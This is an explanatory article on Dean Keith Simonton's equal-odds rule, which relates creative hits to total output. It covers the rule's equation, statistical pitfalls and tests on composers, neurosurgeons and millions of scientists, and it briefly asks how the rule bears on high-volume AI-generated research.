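# The equal-odds rule: creative hits, total output and high-volume AI research

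## What the equal-odds rule says and where it came from

The equal-odds rule, a claim in the psychology of creativity, holds that the share of a person's works that succeed is not systematically related to how many works they produce or when in their career they produce them. If the rule is right, the composers and scientists with the most successes will usually have the most failures too. The American psychologist Dean Keith Simonton, who has spent decades on statistical studies of historical creators, proposed the rule, and its early evidence came from classical music.

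In 1977 Simonton published a study of ten classical composers. He divided each composer's life into consecutive five-year periods and counted the works and the themes (the melodies within works) produced in each. He then used a citation criterion to split each count into major and minor compositions. He found with both counts that quality was "a probabilistic consequence of productive quantity", as he puts it in *Abstracts 1-199*, his list of summaries of his own papers. Each composition had some chance of becoming a major one, so a period with twice as many compositions yielded, on average, about twice as many major ones. Age and physical illness affected how much a composer wrote, but personal stress, social rewards, war and civil unrest made no detectable difference to the total.

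Simonton explains in *Errata* that the study could not detect any straight-line effect of age because he had controlled for both historical time and differences between the composers. A composer's age is the current date minus the year of birth, which never changes, so once an analysis has allowed for the date and the composer's identity, no steady rise or fall with age remains. It can still detect a curve, such as a peak in mid-life. His 1985 study of ten distinguished psychologists had the same flaw. The early work is therefore evidence against a hump or a dip in the success rate over a career, but it could have missed a gradual improvement. Nobody can rerun the original analysis because the 1977 data no longer exist. Kozbelt (2004) reports in *Creativity Over the Lifespan in Classical Composers* that they were lost because of changes in computer technology.

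### Hits, output and eminence

A hit is a work that meets a stated standard of success, such as being widely cited or still performed. Total output is the number of works a creator has finished and released, including hits. The hit ratio is the number of hits divided by total output, so a composer with 200 works, 50 of them still performed, has a hit ratio of 0.25. Eminence is lasting reputation, which researchers measure by citations, prizes or the space a person gets in reference works.

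Studies define a hit differently. Simonton (1991), in *Emergence and realization of genius*, a study of 120 composers, identified hits by their popularity. Studies of scientists usually use citations. Forthmann and Dumas (2022), in *Quantity and Quality in Scientific Productivity*, note that researchers can either sort products into high quality and the rest, or add up a continuous score such as citations, in which case the "hit ratio" is the average quality per product. Kozbelt weighted each composition by its playing time and tried four definitions of a masterpiece, two based on a published list of great works and two on counts of recordings. A stricter standard lowers everybody's ratio, so the absolute figure means little by itself. The rule concerns only whether the ratio changes with output or career stage.

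Total output also excludes unreleased work. A sketch that a composer burned or an experiment that a scientist abandoned after a week counts as neither a hit nor a miss. Any private judgement that creators exercise before release has therefore already affected which works the hit ratio includes.

### Three claims under one name

People who invoke the rule often conflate claims of very different strength. One claim is that, over a single career, a creator's hit ratio does not systematically rise or fall with age. If so, a period without hits is mostly a period of low output, and the creator's best work will most probably appear when output is highest. Simonton has defended this claim since the composer study.

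He has also defended the claim that prolific creators succeed, on average, with the same share of their works as less prolific ones. In *Scientific Creativity*, Simonton (2021) argues that scientists who seek more creative ideas must risk producing proportionately more uncreative ones, and that the link between quantity and quality should hold both within and across careers.

Neither claim requires everyone to have the same hit ratio. That much stronger claim is called strict equal odds, and Simonton's own version allows the ratio to differ between people. Hambrick (1998), summarising a 1997 paper by Simonton, gives the correlation between quantity and quality as 0.5 to 0.7, well short of perfect. Some creators are perfectionists, with few works and a high share of hits, and others are mass-producers with a low share. Hambrick offers Gregor Mendel, who published only eight papers, as a possible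 perfectionist and Picasso as a possible mass-producer. In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann, Szardenings and colleagues (2020) calculated how widely creators' results would scatter if they all had the same ratio, which gives researchers a baseline for judging actual data. The ratios varied widely among Kozbelt's eighteen composers. By the more inclusive version of the published list, masterpieces made up 18 per cent of Handel's music and 70 per cent of Wagner's.

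The hit ratio can be unrelated to output even when people's ratios differ widely. Suppose that two composers write 50 works each and two others write 200 each, and that in each pair one succeeds 10 per cent of the time and the other 30 per cent. The four end up with 5, 15, 20 and 60 hits. The average ratio is 20 per cent in both pairs, as Simonton's claim about people requires, but strict equal odds is false because one composer in each pair succeeds three times as often as the other. The better of the 50-work composers has 15 hits, close to the 20 of the weaker 200-work composer, who wrote four times as much.

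### Older observations and changing names

People noticed the link between output and success long before Simonton's research. The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet remarked on it nearly two centuries ago, as Young (2023) recounts. In 1954 the psychologist Wayne Dennis showed that nineteenth-century scientists who published more tended to have stronger reputations in the twentieth century, as judged by entries in standard reference works. In 1973 the sociologists of science Jonathan and Stephen Cole reported that scientists with more publications also had more citations to their three best ones. This could happen even if prolific scientists were no better at each paper they wrote, because writing more papers gives a scientist more chances at a highly cited one.

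Simonton could also draw on two regularities in how unevenly people produce. In 1926 Alfred Lotka found that the number of authors with *n* papers falls off roughly as 1/*n*². For every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price later proposed that half the work in a field comes from a number of people equal to the square root of all its contributors. In Young's example, ten people in a field of 100 produce half the published output. In a field of 10,000, 100 people would produce half, or one per cent of contributors, so the law implies that output is more concentrated in larger fields. Hambrick summarises the pattern more simply, saying that the top tenth of contributors make about half of all contributions and the bottom half make only 15 per cent.

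In these forms, Lotka's law and Price's law describe only the volume of work. The equal-odds rule links volume to eminence. If ten scientists in a hundred write half the papers, and their papers are no more likely to succeed than anyone else's, then those ten also have half the hits, on average nine times as many each as the other ninety. In Simonton's account, this is largely why famous people are so often prolific, because reputation depends on hits and hits are proportional to output. Hambrick notes that Price's law fits counts of major works as well as counts of all works, as one would expect if the hit ratio did not depend on output.

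The idea has had several names. Simonton (1988) reviewed the evidence on age and outstanding achievement, including the relation between quantity and quality over a career. Around that time he wrote of a "constant-probability-of-success model", a label he also applied in retrospect to the composer study. Simonton (2022), in *The Blind-Variation and Selective-Retention Theory of Creativity*, calls this term awkward and dates its replacement, "equal-odds rule", to 2003, but Hambrick was already using the newer name in 1998 to describe the 1997 paper. By 2010 Simonton had moved to "equal-odds baseline". "Baseline" is an apt word because individuals can depart from a baseline, and the mathematical form includes a term for those departures.

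Simonton took the idea from a theory that the psychologist Donald Campbell proposed in 1960, in which creators generate ideas without knowing which will succeed, then keep the good ones. Campbell was writing about trials in thought, but Simonton applied the theory to finished products because researchers can count those. He now describes that extrapolation as misleading. The pattern observed in symphonies and papers does not depend on Campbell's theory, but it has to rest on evidence about those works.

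### Why the rule surprised people

Most people expect quality to fall as quantity rises, because an hour spent on a second paper can't be spent improving the first. *Testing the trade-off between productivity and quality in research activities* (2018) raises the possibility that some scientists prefer to publish less in order to publish better. *Quantity and/or Quality?* describes several things that might happen as a researcher's output grows. Top papers might increase more slowly than the total, so that the share of weaker papers rises. They might stop increasing altogether once the researcher runs out of good ideas and starts repeating old ones. On the view it labels "small is beautiful", heavy publishing does harm. Practice or momentum might instead make top papers increase faster than total output. Equal odds is the case of constant returns, where twice as many papers bring twice as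 many top papers and the share of top papers stays the same.

The rule also contradicts the belief that experts improve. Kozbelt observes that music lovers would struggle to name a late major work by Beethoven, Haydn or Verdi that critics do not admire, and would find it even harder to name early works that critics admire as much. If the hit ratio is flat, that impression is an illusion. Writing one masterpiece is then no guarantee that the next piece will be good, and composers write both the most masterpieces and the most forgotten music at the peak of their careers. Kozbelt notes that, under the theory, mass production is the best strategy for anyone who wants to be eminent.

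That consequence caught on. Alex Osborn, the advertising man who invented brainstorming, had long before written that "it is almost axiomatic that quantity breeds quality in ideation", and *Not Quite Equal Odds* describes Simonton's research as the most compelling evidence for the slogan. A Sarnecka Lab post (2017) tells researchers that Simonton's best-fitting models were strict equal-odds models, in which every piece of work had the same chance of becoming a hit, regardless of which scientist produced it or when in their career. Young discusses the subject under the heading "To Produce Better Work, Increase Your Output".

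The advice to produce more goes beyond the finding. With a constant hit ratio, doubling output doubles both hits and misses, so the average work is no better. (The single best work will probably be better, for the same reason as with the numbers in the hat.) The gain also depends on a person's own ratio, and someone whose works almost never succeed gains very little from making more. More seriously, Simonton compared people and periods as he found them, so his finding doesn't show that a composer who decided to write twice as many pieces would have kept the same ratio. A composer's productive years may have been years of good health and plentiful ideas, and the ideas may have produced both the volume and the hits.

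A scientist doesn't have enough hours to write a hundred times as many papers. AI systems that can produce research cheaply remove much of that limit, and their operators can raise total output more or less at will. Simonton derived his rule from people who had already decided which of their ideas were worth finishing. The rule gives no estimate of an AI system's hit ratio and no guarantee that the ratio would hold after such a large increase in output. Could cheap AI research in very large quantities, most of it unsuccessful, still match the output of people who choose carefully what to work on?

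## The equation behind the rule and what it predicts

One line of algebra expresses the equal odds baseline, as researchers now call the rule:

H = ρT + u

H is a creator's number of hits, T is total output, and ρ (rho) is the average hit ratio in the group under study. The last term, u, is the gap between a creator's actual hits and the average for someone with that output. If ρ is 0.2, a composer with 50 works should have about 10 hits, and one who has 15 has a u of +5. *Cumulative advantage and citation performance of repeat authors in scholarly journals* quotes Simonton's description of the relationship between hits and works as "positive, linear, stochastic, and stable". In the equation, the relationship is positive because ρ is above zero, linear because each extra work adds the same expected number of hits, and stochastic (partly random) because of u. Stability is a further claim that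 ρ stays the same from one period to the next.

Forthmann and Dumas describe u as a mixture of a researcher's capacity for good work, the advantages of an institution, and luck, which the model cannot separate. They estimated it for 50 eminent American neurosurgeons. A 1987 study had placed one of them, Elsberg, among the ten most creative, using measures that drew on both output and hits. When Forthmann and Dumas measured quality by citations, he came 42nd of the 50 on u, because he had far fewer citations than expected for someone with so many papers.

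The equation treats u as random only in the sense that T does not predict it, so ability could still play a part in success. Forthmann, Weiss and Goecke, in *A cognitive interpretation is not at odds with equal odds*, asked whether cognitive ability could explain the part of creative performance that the number of ideas does not, and they argue that this explanation is compatible with the model.

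### Where the slope and the scatter come from

*On the Conceptual Overlap between the Fluency Contamination Effect in Divergent Thinking* (Forthmann, Szardenings and Dumas, 2020) shows how to derive the baseline in a few steps from the assumption that a creator's hit ratio is independent of total output.

Call the hit ratio R, so that H = R × T by definition. When two quantities are independent, the average of their product equals the product of their averages. Writing E for the average over all creators, this gives E(H) = E(R) × E(T), and therefore E(R) = E(H)/E(T). The typical creator's hit ratio equals the whole group's hits divided by the whole group's works. Now take only the creators with some particular output, say 50 works. Their average ratio is also E(R), so on average they have 50 × E(R) hits. The same holds at every other level of output, which puts the averages on a straight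 line through the origin with slope

ρ = E(H)/E(T)

The amount of scatter around the line follows too. Since u averages zero at every level of output, it is uncorrelated with T, and the variance of H (the average squared distance from its mean) splits into a part due to differences in output and a part due to u. Subtracting the first part leaves

Var(u) = Var(H) − (E(H)/E(T))² × Var(T)

The four imaginary composers from the previous section provide a check on the formula. They wrote 50, 50, 200 and 200 works and had 5, 15, 20 and 60 hits. That is 100 hits from 500 works, so ρ is 0.2. The variance of their hits is 437.5 and the variance of their outputs is 5,625, so the formula gives 437.5 − 0.04 × 5,625 = 212.5. The direct calculation gives the same result. The line predicts 10, 10, 40 and 40 hits, the actual hits differ from those predictions by −5, +5, −20 and +20, and the average of the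 squared differences is 212.5.

The straight line requires only that creators at every level of output have the same *average* ratio. Full independence between ratio and output is a stronger condition, and it can't hold when H is a count of works, because somebody with one work must have a ratio of 0 or 1, while somebody with 200 works can have almost any ratio in between. Researchers usually test for zero correlation between ratio and output. This is a weaker condition than equal averages, because a ratio that rose with output and then fell could also produce a correlation of zero.

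If the ratio of hits to works (H/T) changes with output, the graph of hits against works is usually a curve. For example, if H/T = a + bT, then H = aT + bT². Forthmann and Dumas therefore say that a correlation between ratio and output would require a squared term in the equation. But the ratio can also change when the graph is a straight line. If H = 2 + 0.1T, a creator with 20 works has 4 hits (20 per cent) and one with 200 works has 22 (11 per cent). The rule therefore requires a straight line that passes through the origin.

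### Twenty works against two hundred

Strict equal odds, in which everyone has the same underlying ratio, is the easiest version to calculate with. For example, each work might have a 10 per cent chance of becoming a hit, independently of the others.

At a hit rate of 10 per cent, a creator with 20 works can expect 2 hits. The standard deviation, a measure of how far results typically stray from the average, is the square root of 20 × 0.1 × 0.9, or about 1.3. The chance of having no hits is 0.9 multiplied by itself 20 times, or 12 per cent. A creator with 200 works can expect 20 hits, with a standard deviation of about 4.2, and will usually have between 12 and 28. The chance of having no hits is then less than one in a billion.

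The two creators are equally good at each piece of work, but an observer who knew only their hits would think one of them far more gifted. One in eight creators with 20 works would leave nothing that anyone remembers.

The underlying ratio could also differ between people. If half of all creators succeeded 5 per cent of the time and the other half 15 per cent, whatever their output, the average would still be 10 per cent.

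| | 20 works | 200 works |
|---|---|---|
| **Everyone at 10 per cent** | | |
| Expected hits | 2 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 1.3 | 4.2 |
| Chance of no hits | 12% | less than 1 in a billion |
| **Half at 5 per cent, half at 15 per cent** | | |
| Expected hits | 2 | 20 |
| Standard deviation | 1.7 | 10.8 |
| Chance of no hits | 20% | about 1 in 57,000 |

The expected numbers of hits and the line are the same as before. Only the scatter has changed, much more so for the prolific creators. Among people with 20 works, the weaker half average 1 hit and the stronger half average 3, a difference that is easily obscured by chance. Among people with 200 works, the averages are 10 and 30, and the two groups barely overlap.

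A large difference in output can still outweigh a difference in ability. The weaker creator can expect 10 hits from 200 works and the stronger one 3 hits from 20, because a tenfold advantage in volume outweighs a threefold advantage in hit ratio. The less prolific creator would need a hit ratio more than ten times as high to come out ahead. Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) built a similar model of scientific careers in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, with separate terms for productivity, individual ability and luck.

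### The tilted funnel

On a graph with total output along the bottom and hits up the side, the points for individual creators should therefore lie close together on the left and fan out to the right, because the number of hits varies most among prolific creators. Forthmann and Dumas call this pattern the tilted funnel.

The funnel arises partly because nobody can have fewer than zero hits or more hits than works. A creator with 20 works can have 0 to 20 hits, and one with 200 works can have 0 to 200. When ρ is 0.1, there is far more room above the line than below it, so the most successful people tend to be far above the average and the least successful only a little below. The funnel is widest when about half of all works succeed and narrows to a line when nearly all succeed or nearly all fail.

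How fast the funnel widens depends on what causes the scatter. Luck partly cancels out over many works, so under strict equal odds the standard deviation grows with the square root of output, and ten times as many works produce only about 3.2 times the spread. Differences in ability don't cancel out, so if one person's hit ratio is three times another's, the gap between their numbers of hits grows in proportion to their output. In the mixed example, the spread grows about 6.5-fold between 20 and 200 works, and at still larger outputs its growth gets closer to proportional.

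Forthmann and Dumas build this into a second version of the equation, H = ρTu, in which u multiplies the expected number of hits instead of being added to it. A researcher with a u of 2 has twice as many hits as the average person with the same output, whether that output is 10 papers or 300. This version, with an added allowance for chance in each count, fit the neurosurgeons' data best of the models they tried.

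Researchers can look for the funnel with quantile regression, which fits lines to the lower and upper parts of a distribution as well as the middle. Among the neurosurgeons, the line with a fifth of the people below it rose by 1.3 citations per additional paper, and the line with four fifths below it rose by 5.6. The baseline requires a funnel, but finding one is weak evidence for the baseline because other patterns also produce funnels. If people with 20 works succeeded 10 per cent of the time and people with 200 works only 5 per cent of the time, the equal-odds rule would be false, but the standard deviation of the number of successes would still rise from 1.3 to 3.1.

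The amount of scatter is more revealing. If everyone has the same ratio and each work has an independent chance of being a hit, the variance of hits around the line should average ρ(1 − ρ) × E(T). For the four composers that is 0.2 × 0.8 × 125, or 20. The actual variance is 212.5, more than ten times as large, so luck alone would be a poor explanation of the differences between them (though with only four people, a real study would need a formal test). In *Strict Equal Odds*, Forthmann and colleagues turned this comparison into a test that works on the summary figures in old publications, so it can be used even when the original data are lost.

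A group with significantly less scatter than strict equal odds predicts fits neither version, because differences between people can only add to the scatter that luck produces. This would happen if, for instance, every creator had exactly one hit for every ten works. Forthmann and colleagues regard such a result as strong evidence against the equal odds baseline.

### Which tests are informative

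The fact that prolific creators have more hits is often cited in favour of the rule but is close to worthless as a test of it, because hits are part of total output. Statisticians call this the part-whole problem. If equal numbers of creators have 20 works and 200 works, and all have a 10 per cent hit ratio, the correlation between hits and output is about 0.94. If the prolific group's ratio is only 5 per cent, so that the rule is badly wrong, the correlation is still about 0.86. It reaches zero only if that group's ratio falls to 1 per cent, so that their extra 180 works produce no extra hits.

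Psychologists met the same difficulty in tests of divergent thinking, which ask people for as many ideas as possible, such as uses for a brick. Scorers count a person's answers, which they call fluency, and how many of those answers are original. People who give more answers usually have more original ones too, so the originality score partly measures fluency. Researchers call this the fluency contamination effect. Forthmann, Szardenings and Dumas derived the equal odds baseline from an existing mathematical description of that effect. This scoring problem is therefore algebraically the same as the equal-odds theory of scientific success.

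Michalska-Smith and Allesina (2017), in *And, not or*, showed a related effect of sample size using the publications of members of the US National Academy of Sciences. They took one member with more than 1,000 publications and drew random samples of different sizes from that person's papers, repeating each draw 1,000 times. Larger samples tended to have a higher maximum citation count and a lower minimum, simply because they contained more papers. They then repeated their main analysis after shuffling each author's citation counts among that author's papers, which removes any real connection between quantity and quality. The shuffled data gave nearly the same pattern as the real data.

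An informative test is whether H/T changes with T. *Quantity and/or Quality?* reports that researchers in agricultural and food science with one paper had an average of 0.03 top-cited papers, and those with two had 0.08. Some increase is expected because two papers are two chances, and equal odds would predict 0.06. These two groups alone suggest that returns increase with output, but across all levels of productivity the field showed roughly constant returns, so comparing neighbouring groups can mislead.

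Another approach is to force the line through the origin, set its slope to the average number of hits divided by the average output, and see whether a line with a free slope and intercept fits better. If it doesn't, the baseline describes the data with fewer assumptions. Comparing the scatter around the line with the formula for Var(u) provides a cross-check. The scatter is larger than predicted when prolific creators have lower ratios, in which case the true line is flatter than E(H)/E(T), and smaller than predicted when they have higher ratios.

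Forthmann (2025) argues in *Disentangling Quantity and Quality in the Assessment of Creative Productions* that determining whether quantity improves quality or reduces it requires understanding the technical details. Several of these details can reverse a conclusion.

Hit ratios based on a few works are very noisy. If the underlying ratio is 10 per cent, about one in 26 people with eight papers will have three or more hits by luck, an apparent ratio of at least 37.5 per cent. A list of the creators with the highest hit ratios will therefore include many people who produced little and were lucky, and some supposed perfectionists may be among them. Forthmann and Dumas found that estimates of u were most uncertain for the neurosurgeons with the fewest papers.

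Noise also weakens correlations. Suppose half the people in a sample have 5 works each, with a 10 per cent chance of success per work, and the other half have 10 works each, with a 15 per cent chance. The more productive group's success rate is 50 per cent higher, a serious violation of equal odds, but the expected correlation between hit ratio and output is only about 0.2. If the groups had 50 and 100 works per person instead, with the same chances of success, the expected correlation would be about 0.54. A correlation near zero is therefore much weaker support for the rule when people have short publication lists than when they have long ones.

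The choice of whom to study can create a trend where none exists. A historian might include only creators with at least one hit, because reference works omit everybody else. If the true hit ratio is 10 per cent for everyone, sampled creators with 5 works will have an average ratio of 24 per cent, and those with 200 works will have the expected 10 per cent. The first figure is too high because most creators with 5 works have no hits and so are missing from the sample. The historian would wrongly conclude that prolific people produce worse work. Forthmann and Dumas acknowledge a related weakness in the neurosurgeon sample, where every member was eminent and less productive surgeons had no chance of inclusion.

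The result also depends on the threshold for counting a paper as a hit. If the threshold is so low that nearly every paper counts, H is nearly equal to T, everyone's ratio is close to 1, and the rule is almost certain to hold. Among the neurosurgeons, output had a correlation of 0.86 with the number of papers cited at least once and 0.61 with total citations. Individual rankings on u also changed with the measure. Scoville ranked third by citations and ninth by the number of cited papers, while Penfield went from sixth to second. If the threshold is very high, most people have no hits and the ratios contain little information. Equal odds can also hold at one threshold and fail at another. For example, prolific scientists might have the same proportion of cited papers as everyone else but a higher proportion of papers that change a field.

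Using total citations for H removes the need to set a bar for hits, but it changes the mathematics. A single paper can collect thousands of citations, so H is no longer part of T and can far exceed it. One famous paper can also dominate a person's average. The derivation of the slope still works because it uses only averages, but the upper edge of the funnel and the die-rolling formula for strict equal odds no longer apply.

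### What the equation leaves open

Researchers estimate ρ from the group they study, and the derivation doesn't imply that another group would have the same value. One kind of producer might average 20 works each and succeed with 30 per cent of them, while another might average 2,000 each and succeed with 1 per cent. Within each group, the hit ratio could be unrelated to output, yet pooling the two would show a strong negative relationship between them. Applying the first group's ratio to the second would predict an average of 600 hits each, when the true average was 20.

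The equation also doesn't predict what happens when someone decides to produce more. Suppose a scientist normally publishes 20 papers, 10 per cent of them hits, and sets aside 180 weaker ideas that would succeed 2 per cent of the time. Publishing everything would raise the expected number of hits from 2 to 5.6 and cut the hit ratio to 2.8 per cent. Even if every scientist in a sample had weaker ideas like these, the data would still fit H = ρT + u as long as none of them published those ideas.

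## How the rule has fared in tests

Researchers have compared hit ratios with output in groups ranging from ten psychologists to 28 million authors. Average citations per paper are almost unrelated to how much a scientist publishes, much as the rule predicts. But in most fields, a larger share of prolific scientists' papers are among the very most cited, and a study of eighteen composers found that most improved their hit ratios with age.

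### Average citations per work

The largest direct test of the equal odds baseline used three datasets. The first covers 1,520,967 inventors whose patents all date from 1980 to 2003. The second covers 1,742 psychologists in German-speaking countries, about four fifths of the psychology researchers working there in 2010. The third covers 20,296 scientists from many disciplines, each with a career of at least 20 years and at least 15 publications. In this test, the hit ratio is a person's average number of citations per patent or paper.

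| | Inventors | Psychologists | Scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of output with total citations | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Correlation of output with average citations | 0.04 | −0.0004 | 0.07 |
| Variance around the line, relative to the baseline's prediction | 0.83 | 1.29 | 0.87 |

The correlations with total citations are the least informative figures here, since people who publish more have more papers for others to cite. (The published text puts the highest of them at 0.77, which doesn't match the accompanying table, but little depends on it.)

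The baseline's main prediction is that average citations per work don't depend on total output, and the data for psychologists fit this almost exactly. Prolific inventors and scientists had slightly more citations per work than their less productive colleagues. In samples of that size, these correlations are very unlikely to be due to chance, but output accounted for only about 0.5 per cent of the variation in average citations among the scientists and less than 0.2 per cent among the inventors.

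The variance around the line was 17 per cent smaller than predicted among the inventors and 13 per cent smaller among the scientists, which is also what we would expect if prolific people have higher hit ratios. Among the psychologists it was 29 per cent larger, but the sample was small and its citation counts were very uneven, so the difference could be due to chance.

The baseline predicts a line through the origin, which fitted the data for psychologists and scientists very well and for inventors slightly less well. All three groups also showed the tilted funnel. Near the bottom of the citation range, one standard deviation more output went with only 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations more citations, compared with 1.2 to 1.5 near the top.

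If the hit ratio is fully independent of output, the whole distribution of average citations should be the same at every level of output, but the median inventor's average rose by one citation for about every three additional patents. Chance could produce much of this rise. Most patents attract few citations and a handful attract a great many, so someone with a single patent usually falls below the overall average. Someone with ten patents is much more likely to have a highly cited one and so to end up close to the overall average. The median therefore rises with output even if prolific inventors' patents are no better. This effect matters here because 58 per cent of the inventors belonged to one output group, almost certainly those with just one patent.

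The psychologists may have fitted the rule best because they were the most alike. In Simonton's theory, people in a field draw on the same stock of ideas. Pooling different fields can create a correlation that exists in none of them, for example if biologists publish more papers than mathematicians and also receive more citations per paper. Sample size could also explain the result, since a true correlation of 0.04, the same as the inventors', could have come out as zero by chance among only 1,742 people.

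### Perfectionists and mass producers

A flat average can hide large differences between individuals. Sociologists of science such as Stephen and Jonathan Cole have long distinguished perfectionists, who have a low T and a positive u in the equation, from mass producers, who have a high T and a negative u. If everyone were one or the other, the hit ratio would fall as output rose and the rule would fail. The rule can hold only if there are also enough people who publish a lot of good work, and enough who publish little and without success.

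The 50 neurosurgeons whom Forthmann and Dumas reanalysed fit the baseline on average, but six had clearly higher hit ratios than the rest when citations measured quality: Matson, Ingraham, Scoville, Dandy, Cushing and Penfield. The model gives each surgeon a credible interval, a range that probably contains the true value. The only overlap between the intervals of these six and those of the other 44 was between Penfield's and Baldwin's. Penfield and Elsberg were both among the surgeons with the most papers, but Penfield's hit ratio was in the top six and Elsberg's was near the bottom. Forthmann and Dumas call Elsberg a mass producer, and he came 48th of the 50 when they instead counted papers with at least one citation.

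Forthmann and Dumas also fitted a model in which every surgeon had the same underlying ratio. It predicted the data much worse than the model that allowed for individual differences. The citation results probably exaggerate the gap, because both models treat every citation as a separate event. One paper with 300 citations counts as 300 pieces of evidence that its author is good, although it may have been a single stroke of luck. Counting papers with at least one citation avoids that problem, and on that measure the surgeons' intervals overlapped far more. The model with individual differences still predicted better, by about three standard errors, so the surgeons probably did differ, though by less than their citation counts suggest.

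Publishing a lot seems to be the better route to a reputation. Larivière and Costas (2016) report in *How Many Is Too Many?* that Gregory Feist's 1997 study of 99 male scholars at prestigious American universities found eminence to be more closely associated with high output than with selective publishing. Feist's measure of eminence combined peer-rated creativity, visibility and honours. Part of the result therefore comes from the measure, since people who publish a lot are more visible almost by definition. High output and a high hit ratio can also go together. Eight of the ten neurosurgeons whom the 1987 study picked as the most creative were in the top ten on u, although their citations had counted towards their selection.

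### The share of top-cited papers

Larivière and Costas set a much higher bar, counting a paper as a hit only if it was among the 1 per cent most cited in its field and year, excluding self-citations. Their data cover 28,078,476 authors who first published between 1980 and 2013. If output made no difference, about 1 per cent of papers would be hits at every level of output.

Among authors who started between 1981 and 1985, the share of papers in the top group rose with output in every broad field. In medicine and the life sciences, people with fewer than 10 papers generally had under 1 per cent in the top group, and people with more than 200 had between 2 and 3 per cent. Natural scientists needed about 45 papers to reach 1 per cent. Social and behavioural scientists with 40 to 60 papers had between 1.5 and 4 per cent. Output still mattered more than the hit ratio. A medical researcher with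 10 papers could expect about 0.1 top papers, and one with 200 could expect four to six. Output accounts for a factor of 20 in that 40- to 60-fold difference, and the higher hit ratio accounts for a factor of two or three.

A threefold rise in the hit ratio can coexist with correlations of 0.04 and 0.07. Larivière and Costas averaged over everyone with the same number of papers, which removes most of the luck, whereas a correlation across individuals includes it. Suppose that 99 in every 100 researchers have 10 papers each, and each paper has a 0.8 per cent chance of being a top paper. The remaining researcher has 200 papers, each with a 2.5 per cent chance. The prolific researcher's expected hit ratio is about three times as high, yet the expected correlation between ratio and output is only 0.06. Averaging also makes the trend lines that Larivière and Costas report look stronger. In medicine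 and the life sciences, the line accounts for 83 per cent of the variation between group averages, but output would account for far less of the variation between individual researchers.

The pattern was different for authors who started between 2009 and 2013. In medicine and the life sciences, the share of top papers rose until authors had about 15 papers and then declined, and authors with more than 30 did worse. The share also rose and then fell in the social sciences and the humanities. It kept rising only in the natural sciences. Larivière and Costas suggest that young researchers without permanent posts can't risk being selective. The figures for these newer authors are less reliable, because citations were counted only to the end of 2013 and their papers had very little time to collect them.

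Total output also combines career length with publishing pace. Larivière and Costas looked at the two separately and found that researchers with longer careers had a higher share of top papers in most fields. The benefit of a faster pace levelled off at about ten papers a year in medicine and the life sciences. In law, the arts and the humanities, researchers who published less than one paper a year had the highest share of top papers.

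*Quantity and/or Quality?* reports similar results for about 48,000 researchers in Sweden, using their papers from 2008 to 2011. The 6.3 per cent who published more than eleven papers in those four years accounted for 37 per cent of all papers. Under the rule they should also have had 37 per cent of the papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They had 53 per cent, which makes their hit ratio nearly twice everyone else's.

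The Swedish results varied by field. With hits defined as roughly the 3.5 per cent most-cited papers, life scientists with one paper averaged 0.02 hits, and those with 17 to 32 papers averaged 1.07. Even if everyone in the second group had written 32 papers, 3.3 per cent of their papers would be hits, compared with 2 per cent for the first group. Hits also rose faster than output in psychology and in chemistry, physics and engineering, but only in proportion to output in biology and environmental science. In the social sciences, the most productive group had a lower share of hits than the group below it. Computer scientists and mathematicians seemed to reach a ceiling, averaging 0.14 hits whether they had five to eight papers or more. Van den Besselaar and Sandström (2018), in *Quantity does matter as citation impact increases with productivity*, call the overall relationship stronger than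 linear.

Quantity therefore sometimes trades off against quality, but not as a general pattern. Some of the clearest evidence of a trade-off comes from a change in Australian research funding. When funding rewarded the number of publications regardless of where they appeared, researchers published more in journals with high acceptance rates and lower impact, according to earlier work that Larivière and Costas cite.

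### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from how a hit is defined, since equal odds can hold for average citations but fail for the top 1 per cent of most-cited papers. In the Swedish data, the correlation between numbers of papers and hits rose as the threshold was loosened, from about 0.5 for the top 1 per cent to 0.78 for the top 10 per cent and 0.88 for the top 37 per cent. *Quantity and/or Quality?* suggests randomness and junior co-authors as explanations, but the part-whole problem could produce the same pattern, because hits make up more of the total when the threshold is looser.

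Co-authorship is harder to deal with because it can push the result either way. The usual method gives every author full credit for a paper. This favours prolific people, because a laboratory head who joins many successful teams collects many hits, and the most-cited papers tend to have more authors. But it also gives full credit to a doctoral student who writes one famous paper with a productive supervisor and then leaves research. Such students raise the hit ratio of the least productive group, which hides some of the prolific group's advantage.

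Dividing the credit for each paper among its authors reduces the first problem. In the Swedish data, it lowered the most productive group's share of top papers from 53 to 46.8 per cent. The 46.8 per cent can't be compared directly with the group's 37 per cent share of all papers, because dividing the credit would change that figure too.

Very large collaborations can distort the figures for a whole field. Swedish papers in chemistry, physics and engineering had a median of 4 co-authors but a mean of 15.2, so a few must have had very long author lists. In Larivière and Costas's data, young natural scientists with more than 40 papers in about five years had up to seven times the expected share of top papers. Many of them probably belonged to big experiments whose members sign every paper, in which case their numbers would measure the collaboration's success rather than that of anyone's individual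 attempts.

Citation databases also omit important work in some fields. According to *Quantity and/or Quality?*, computer scientists, social scientists and humanities scholars often write for professionals, policy makers or the general public. A leading historian's extra output may consist of books and newspaper articles that the databases don't count, so the apparent ceiling on top papers could be an artefact of the data.

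Citations measure attention as well as quality. Larivière and Costas attribute their main result to cumulative advantage, in which people who publish more become better known and so are cited more. Ulf Sandström, who co-wrote the Swedish study, made a similar point in Times Higher Education's *Academics who publish frequently ‘have more highly cited articles’*, adding that successful scientists attract more postdoctoral researchers, which lets them do more research. According to the article, he also said that the analysis had ruled out senior researchers using their power to add their names to other people's work. The published paper, however, leaves controlling for the number of co-authors to a later study. A higher share of top papers among prolific scientists could therefore mean that they do better work, that they choose better collaborators, or that people pay more attention to papers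 with their names on them.

### Hit ratios over a career

Testing whether hit ratios stay level with age requires studies that follow the same people over time. Simonton did such a study in 1985 with ten psychologists who had won the Distinguished Scientific Contributions Award. He used citations to separate major publications from minor ones and compared four accounts of how careers develop. If psychologists gradually acquire expertise, the share of major publications should rise. If youthful enthusiasm matters most, it should fall. If people have a peak age, it should rise and then fall. If every publication has the same probability of success, it should stay level, with major and minor works increasing and decreasing together.

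Simonton concluded that constant probability fitted best, both within careers and across them. But this study had the same flaw as the 1977 composer study, so it couldn't have detected the steady rise or fall that the expertise and youthful-enthusiasm accounts predict. The result is evidence against only one of the three rival accounts, the one that predicts a peak age.

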